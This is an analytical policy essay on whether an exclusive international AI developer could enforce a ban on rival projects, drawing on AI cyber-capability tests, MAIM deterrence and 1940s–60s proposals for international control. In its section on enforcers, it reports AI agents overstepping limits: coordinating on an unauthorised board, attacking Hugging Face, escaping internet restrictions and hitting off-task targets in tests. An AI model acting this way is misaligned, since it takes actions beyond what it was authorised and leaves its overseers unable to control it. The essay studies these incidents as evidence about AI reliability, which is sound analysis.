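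In a data note of January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues expect that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An exclusive developer that took over today's best laboratories would start with a similar lead. It could widen that lead by keeping chips from everyone else and publishing less.

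Gan's model suggests that a leader can develop AI slowly, stay ahead, and still be in danger from a less careful follower. The leader keeps its lead as long as it uses a little under 1 per cent of its computing power to make its AI more capable, because the follower gains less from copying as it draws close. At that pace, though, the world has a 72 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the follower is running dangerous systems of its own with poorer safety research. The model assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from the leader alone at full speed, so its percentages are only as reliable as that assumption.

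### Breaking into a guarded data centre

If the lead alone won't protect people, the developer may have to disable the rival's project. The best public evidence on whether AI could do that comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from looking for a way in to controlling the whole network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

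The simulated company had no security staff to notice the attack and respond, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that AI can carry out a long attack by itself on a weakly defended network. A secret data centre would be a harder target, because Ruritania could cut it off from the internet, search everyone who entered and keep copies of the unfinished model elsewhere.

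Isolated facilities can still be sabotaged. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009. But Iran soon replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A similar attack might delay Ruritania by a few weeks, which would help during a three-month run, but the developer would have to keep finding new ways in.

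The outcome would depend on the developer's attack relative to Ruritania's defence, and Ruritania would have AI too. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the length of task leading models can do reliably doubles about every 4.2 months. If a follower went through the same stages seven months later, the leader's AI could handle tasks about three times as long. That advantage might be decisive against a bank that updates its software once a year, but it is far from clear that it would be enough against a government expecting the attack.

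Cruder methods may work better. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard and Jeremie Harris found that relatively cheap attacks could disable top American AI data centres for months. If Ruritania's data centre is as vulnerable, states could stop it without superior AI, and an exclusive developer adds little. The developer's own data centres would also be vulnerable, and Ruritania's friends could attack them in return.

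### A rival that can strike back with nuclear weapons

A nuclear power could respond to sabotage by threatening a nuclear strike, and a lead in software would not remove that threat. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on the second strike, the ability to retaliate after an enemy attacks first. An exclusive developer could safely coerce such a country only if its AI could find and destroy nearly all of the country's nuclear weapons, or block the orders to use them.

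*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes several ways AI might do this. Autonomous weapons could attack command centres very quickly, and better analysis of intelligence could reveal where missiles and submarines are hidden. A government might also lose confidence in its weapons merely because it suspected a rival had such abilities. But in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of finding submarines in the open ocean, will probably preserve nuclear deterrence even against a country with much better AI.

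The sceptics have the stronger case, because an attacker has to succeed almost every time. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and an AI-guided attack destroys each with 99 per cent reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. One surviving launcher might destroy several cities. No test has shown anything close to 99 per cent reliability, although nobody can say what superintelligence could do.

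According to a formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a government gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*. Here *I* is the cost of the attack, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* is the chance that the attack leaves nothing to retaliate with. Even when *π* is already high, a small increase can greatly reduce the prize needed. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 112 when *π* is 90 per cent, but only about 11 when it is 99 per cent.

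The same paper assumes that the winner of a race to AGI dominates the loser in every domain, so retaliation plays no part. This presupposes that superior AI could stop a rival, which is the question at issue here. A country that loses the race but keeps its submarines can still retaliate, so the nuclear formula applies until someone can find the submarines.

Small-scale sabotage might still be possible. China would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over an unexplained training failure. It would have more reason to if it found the developer's AI in its military networks, where the intrusion could look like preparation for a first strike. An AI searching China's networks for a hidden project could easily end up there.

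### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an exclusive developer would more likely be the target of an attack than the attacker. A state that saw a rival project nearing dominance would sabotage it, fearing either that the project would succeed or that its owners would lose control of the AI. Since every government can expect this, none should try for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the model of mutual assured destruction.

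*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation. A state might begin by hacking, then corrupt the rival's models, and finally destroy its data centres or the factories that supply its chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on such a ladder in advance, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to prevent mistaken attacks.

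Governments may not be able to tell how close a rival's AI project is to dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and buildings can miss a breakthrough in algorithms. A government that misjudges a rival's progress might attack too late, or start a war over a project nowhere near dominance.

They may also be unwilling to attack. Plan A is meant to guarantee that they can, through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this as a version of MAIM. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would need regular "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's computing power.

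Forethought objects that the comparison with nuclear deterrence supports the opposite conclusion. The United States doesn't attack Russia with nuclear weapons because Russia would respond in kind. By the same logic, China would not destroy American data centres, because it would then lose its own. It would have to give up much of its economy at once to punish a rival that might already have copied its best model somewhere safe. China would also have to destroy the chip factories, since they could replace the lost chips. A president or party leader who took a few days to decide might act too late.

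Gan finds a similar problem with a milder threat, in which the country that was cheated only restarts its own AI development. If leaders believe that a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, they do better to wait than to race even after the other side cheats, so the threat is empty. In his scenario, it becomes credible only after six months of joint safety research, which makes a race less deadly. Fear of AI can thus lead countries to sign an agreement but also make them reluctant to enforce it. Destroying the cheat's computers avoids this particular problem because it lowers the risk from AI.

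MAIM may still describe what some governments would do, since governments have sabotaged and bombed nuclear plants over smaller threats. An exclusive developer would be an obvious target because its mandate is to build what MAIM predicts states will attack. If the United States and China both belonged to it, each could watch the work from inside and would have little reason to wreck it. If China stayed out, MAIM predicts that China would sabotage the project before its lead became too large to overcome.

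The developer could protect itself by hardening and hiding its data centres, but that would also remove one of the few ways outsiders, or its own members, could stop it if it abused its power. Under MAIM, a government accepts a rival's project because it knows it could disable that project, and it loses this assurance if the developer's lead is unassailable.

### An enforcer that exceeds its orders

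Forethought suggests one way to get round reluctant leaders, by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. The decision would then take almost no time. Several incidents in 2026 show that AI systems are far from reliable enough for this.

The most serious incident began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably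 responsible. It had therefore lost control for nine days, in the minimal sense of knowing whom its AI was attacking.

More than one company has had this problem. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models with tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

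In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo treats the Hugging Face attack as an early sign of worse to come, because he expects AI systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. A more cautious reading is that these agents were pursuing the tasks their developers had set, in poorly secured environments, and showed no wish to harm anyone. But enforcement would also give an AI a task to pursue. An agent told to stop Ruritania's training run might break into the foreign company that stores Ruritania's backups, or the power grid that also supplies the country's hospitals.

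The UK AI Security Institute has tested for something similar. It gave an early version of GPT-6 Astra a hacking task in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyberattack safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model also attacked targets outside the task, without being asked, by tampering with software those targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

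Astra may have overstepped more often because it was more willing to, or only because it was better at completing such an attack. The reason matters for fixing the model, but it makes little difference to the target's owner. Either way, the comparison weakens the case for enforcement through a lead, because the developer would want to use its most capable system. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a deployed system would have its safeguards on. But those safeguards work partly by making a model refuse to carry out cyberattacks, so an enforcer could not use them in that form. The enforcer would need an AI that attacks only the networks it is told to attack.

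Even a small rate of error would add up over many operations. If the AI exceeded its orders in 1 per cent of operations, the chance of it doing so at least once in 50 operations would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If one of those failures reached a nuclear power's military network, it could do more harm than the violation the operation was meant to stop.

People could approve each step, but having a human read and understand every action slows an AI to human speed, and the case for using it depended on speed. The developer could instead use an AI that is weaker but better understood, though it may be unable to get into a well-guarded site, which is the weak-act dilemma again. A weaker AI might still help search satellite images or plan an operation for soldiers and engineers to carry out.

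An exclusive developer would at least lose less by shelving a model that failed its tests than OpenAI did, because it would have no competitors. The decision would be hard if its best system had failed such a test and inspectors reported that Ruritania would finish in seven weeks. The developer could then use the system anyway or ask governments to send their own saboteurs.

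## Whether great powers would let an international body coerce them

An exclusive developer could lawfully disable a forbidden project in the United States or China only if those countries had agreed to create a body with that power. Governments have considered arming an international body several times in the past century, and each time the great powers had to ask what it might do to them.

In February 1932, at the League of Nations disarmament conference in Geneva, the French war minister André Tardieu proposed that countries could keep heavy bombers only if they made them available for the League to use against an aggressor. Airliners could carry bombs, so he also wanted international control of civil aviation. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade to have an air force, saw the proposal as a way to preserve French superiority. Britain and the United States did not want an international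 force. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, and the conference never adopted the proposal.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) suggest in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that aviation may be the second-best historical parallel for controlling a powerful new technology. They prefer the early years of atomic energy, when influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up.

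### One owner for every dangerous plant

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including David Lilienthal as chairman and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that built the first bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their proposal, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

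The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It alone would mine uranium and thorium, make material that could fuel a bomb, and study atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and produce radioactive isotopes under licence. The Authority would lease them fuel that had been "denatured", or made hard to use in a bomb.

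The Authority also had to know more about atomic energy than any government did, so that it would be the first to learn of a new route to a bomb. This advantage resembles the capability lead of an exclusive AI developer, but it was meant only to help the Authority notice a violation, not to overpower the violator.

The Authority could not even defend its own plants. Barnard and colleagues thought a UN guard would be "little more than a token" against the host country. They would spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have similar ones. According to the final section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, the seizure would also be a clear sign of warlike intent, and the other countries could respond alone or together.

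Even if countries had equal plants, one could still get a head start. Suppose that making a bomb in a seized plant takes 12 months, and that the first country to seize one has already done three months of the work in secret. It has a bomb nine months after the seizure. If the other countries hesitate for a month before taking over their own plants, they have bombs 13 months after the first seizure, which gives the first country a four-month lead.

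Iklé later argued that merely restoring the balance would not deter cheating, and this plan would have done little more than restore it. But the plan did not require any great power to accept punishment by an international body.

### Baruch's punishments

President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American plan to the UN. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, Baruch accepted most of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan but made one major change, on enforcement. The earlier plan had left out punishment because its authors did not want to suggest they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

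Both Baruch's plan and the earlier one by Barnard and colleagues prepared for a country that broke its word. Barnard and colleagues expected other governments to decide on the response when it happened, whereas Baruch wanted to fix the response beforehand. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) draws the contrast too sharply when it describes the earlier plan as based on trust and Baruch's as based on enforcement.

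In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for set penalties against anyone who illegally possessed a bomb or the material for one, seized the Authority's property, interfered with its work or ran a dangerous project without its licence. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He warned that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

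Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, and spoke of "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". This comes close to the modern argument for enforcement through a lead. But he did not propose to give the Authority bombs or troops, and he left open what the penalties would be and who would carry them out.

Acheson opposed the punishment clause because only the United States was strong enough to punish the Soviet Union for a violation. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders could only see the clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance backing an American threat of war. He thought a treaty could usefully provide at most a clear warning, after which other countries would decide for themselves what to do.

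### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan five days after Baruch's speech. Under it, governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out a system of control. The Americans instead wanted to reduce their arsenal in stages, each after a further step in international control, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
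|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| Response to a violation | Other countries act, alone or together | Penalties that governments fix in advance | Security Council sanctions |
| Veto over punishment | Not addressed | None | Kept |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Left to negotiation | After controls work | Before controls exist |

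Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union was building its own bombs, and its plan would have had the United States destroy the American ones before anyone could check for such work. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and handed over its uranium while the United States still had bombs.

Gromyko complained that the American plan protected a monopoly, and he had some grounds for this even before Baruch changed the plan. Barnard and colleagues had assured American readers that if the arrangement collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position" because it would still have plants on its own soil.

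On 24 July Gromyko rejected both the Authority and the loss of the veto (Papers Past, *Russia Rejects Plan*). A week later he said that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy*). He therefore accepted international sanctions in principle, as long as the Soviet Union could veto any against itself.

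He was still arguing for an immediate ban in February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He told the Council that governments had banned poison gas, so they should be able to ban atomic bombs before working out the controls. But as Summerscales points out, the 1925 agreement on gas prohibited only its use. Countries could keep gas to retaliate with, so a country that cheated gained much less than it would by cheating on an atomic ban after the others had destroyed their bombs.

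By then the UN commission had approved a report containing Baruch's proposals. The vote on 30 December 1946 was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never gave it. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

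### How far the punishment clause explains the failure

The vote shows why the Soviet Union valued its veto. It had one reliable ally on a commission of twelve. If a similar majority had decided whether the Soviet Union was cheating and how to punish it, Soviet leaders would have depended on the fairness of governments that usually sided with the United States. Time reported that even some delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Summerscales adds that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan but rejected Baruch's at once.

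Dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan, though, because Gromyko rejected the Authority as well. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Carnegie Endowment (2005) also points to Stalin's refusal to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty.

Cables from Stalin's archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that the negotiations were partly a performance. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his government looked weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This was a real change in the Soviet position, but it left the veto in place and did not slow the bomb programme. Forty years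 later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin did not believe Truman would give up his either.

Stalin had reason to doubt that the United States was committed to international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. In July, Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

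Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The punishment clause made the Soviet refusal quicker and easier to defend in public, but either Stalin's wish for a bomb or the quarrel over who should disarm first would probably have caused the failure without it. The case is therefore weak evidence that removing the veto makes a plan fail. It is better evidence that a great power will not hand its most important weapons programme to a body in which its rivals have more votes, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is only one case.

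### An army for the Security Council

The permanent members had already promised the Security Council an army in Article 43 of the UN Charter. Member states would sign agreements to provide troops, aircraft and bases whenever the Council called for them. The permanent members had little to fear from this army, since each could veto any use of it against their own country.

They still could not agree on what the force should look like. In April 1947 the military chiefs of the five permanent members reported that they had settled 25 of 41 basic principles. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to provide forces of the same size and kind, and wanted the troops to go home soon after each operation. The United States wanted each country to contribute what it was best at, which for the Americans meant ships and long-range aircraft. The United States proposed about 20 divisions of ground troops,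 while the Soviet Union thought 12 would be enough. By the summer of 1948 the talks had stalled. American diplomats were also negotiating over atomic energy in this period, and the Department of State's *United States policy at the United Nations* covers the two subjects together.

No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The permanent members were safe from the army themselves, but each worried about what its rivals might do elsewhere in the UN's name. Soviet leaders did not want American bombers at foreign bases under a UN flag. An exclusive developer could cause a similar dispute. Even if its charter forbade it to act against China, Chinese leaders would care whether it could disable computers in one of China's allies.

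The United States revived the idea on a much larger scale in September 1961, when President Kennedy presented the UN with a plan for complete disarmament. Countries would disarm in three stages until they had only the forces they needed to keep order at home. Meanwhile, a UN Peace Force would grow until no country could challenge it. The American and Soviet governments had just agreed on a list of principles that included such a force.

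The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on who would command the force. A Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 left it under the Security Council, kept the veto, and divided command equally among Western, communist and neutral countries. The Americans left open whether the force would have nuclear weapons. Neither government took any step towards creating it, and later that year they came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

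### Schelling's international force

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied threats and bargaining, wrote in 1962 that an international force stronger than any combination of countries would amount to a world government, whatever the disarmament treaty called it. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), he discussed the relation between such a force and industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He told readers not to expect an ideal strategy for the force, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union.

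The force would need a weapon that could frighten a great power. Without nuclear weapons, it might lose to a country that had secretly kept ten bombs. If it had them, it could threaten to destroy that country's cities, but most of the people it killed would have had no part in the violation. Schelling had earlier doubted whether anyone would believe such a threat from an international authority. He also wondered whether a surprise attack might destroy the authority's weapons, and whether its members could bring themselves to make such a terrible decision together.

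A large country could exploit that hesitation by rearming slowly. It might reopen one arms factory, then call up some reservists, then stop inspectors at one gate. No single step would seem to justify killing thousands of people, but after two years the country might have an army.

The force could try to occupy the country instead. Military planners sometimes assume that keeping order in an occupied country takes about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. The Soviet Union had about 225 million people in 1963, so the force would have needed about 4.5 million soldiers, and every other country would have had to live with an army of that size.

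An international force would also have trouble planning for its most important task, which is fighting one of the great powers that pay for it. Schelling noted that NATO could not openly prepare for some contingencies because its members found them too sensitive. The force's staff officers would face the same difficulty, since they would have to work alongside Americans while writing plans for attacking the United States.

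The countries paying for the force would also want protection from it. Schelling didn't specify a chain of command, but mentioned that a distrustful political authority might appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. According to ancient historians, one of Rome's two commanders used his day to start the battle of Cannae in 216 BC, against the other's advice, and Hannibal destroyed the army. Splitting the command kept either man from controlling the army for long, but it also made the army worse at fighting.

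Disarmed countries might protect themselves in a more dangerous way, by preparing to rearm. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, predicted that a dozen or more countries would keep plans to rebuild their bombs at short notice and to strike one another's nuclear plants preemptively. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote (quoted in First Things, 2009).

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that great powers would never have disarmed without first creating stronger enforcement than the Security Council offers. They could then expect a quick conventional military response to any violation, it argued, so they would be less tempted to rearm and less alarmed if a rival did. This is a fair answer if the great powers have accepted such enforcement, but the record from 1932 to 1962 gives little reason to expect they would.

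### An exclusive AI developer in place of the army

Governments could have approved Kennedy's Peace Force without giving it nuclear weapons. They would find it harder to withhold the most dangerous abilities from an exclusive AI developer, because an AI that is very good at writing and repairing software is probably also good at breaking into it. By funding the research, they might create a body that could coerce them, even if coercion were not part of its mandate.

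An international body could also make smaller threats with an AI than with a bomb. It might threaten to corrupt one training run, which would kill nobody, so a government would find the threat easier to believe. It could respond to a slow violation step by step, whereas with an army it would have to choose between ignoring the violation and starting a war. But a body that can act easily is likely to act more often, which gives great powers another reason to refuse it this power.

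Spreading data centres among countries would also work differently from spreading nuclear plants. In 1946 a country that seized a plant would still have needed months to make a bomb. If each member's data centres held a working copy of the developer's AI, a government that sent in troops might have the AI the same day. The other members would have their own copies, so the balance of power might survive. But several frightened governments would then be running the AI at once without the developer's precautions, which would be worse if the danger is that people lose control of it. Encryption and kill switches could make a seizure less useful, if they worked in time.

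A bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so the designers of an international force could concentrate on restraining the people in command, through votes, vetoes and divided commands. Those safeguards would not be enough with AI, which can exceed its orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

AI also has far more civilian value than uranium had in 1946, when a government could have handed over its uranium without disrupting banks or hospitals. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major economic technology and that private companies do most of the development. A great power would therefore lose much more by giving AI up to an international body. They add that more nuclear weapons bring little strategic advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point where the advantage levels off. A great power that accepted second place in AI could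 not be sure how far behind it would end up.

An international body can also offer countries a technology's civilian benefits. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons, which led to the creation of the IAEA four years later. Summerscales notes that some countries that received this help, including India, built weapons anyway.

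Zaidi and Dafoe thought the present looked better than 1946 in one respect, because the great powers were no longer divided by incompatible economic systems and knew much more about each other. But they wrote that in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

In trade, great powers have accepted penalties that they cannot veto. When the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, its members agreed that a ruling would stand unless all of them, including the winner, voted against it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can raise tariffs on the loser's goods up to a set amount. The United States lost a case over its steel tariffs in 2003 and withdrew them after the European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Such penalties are limited, and member countries impose them rather than the organization itself. Even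 so, the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 a country that loses a case has been able to stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court with too few judges to hear it.
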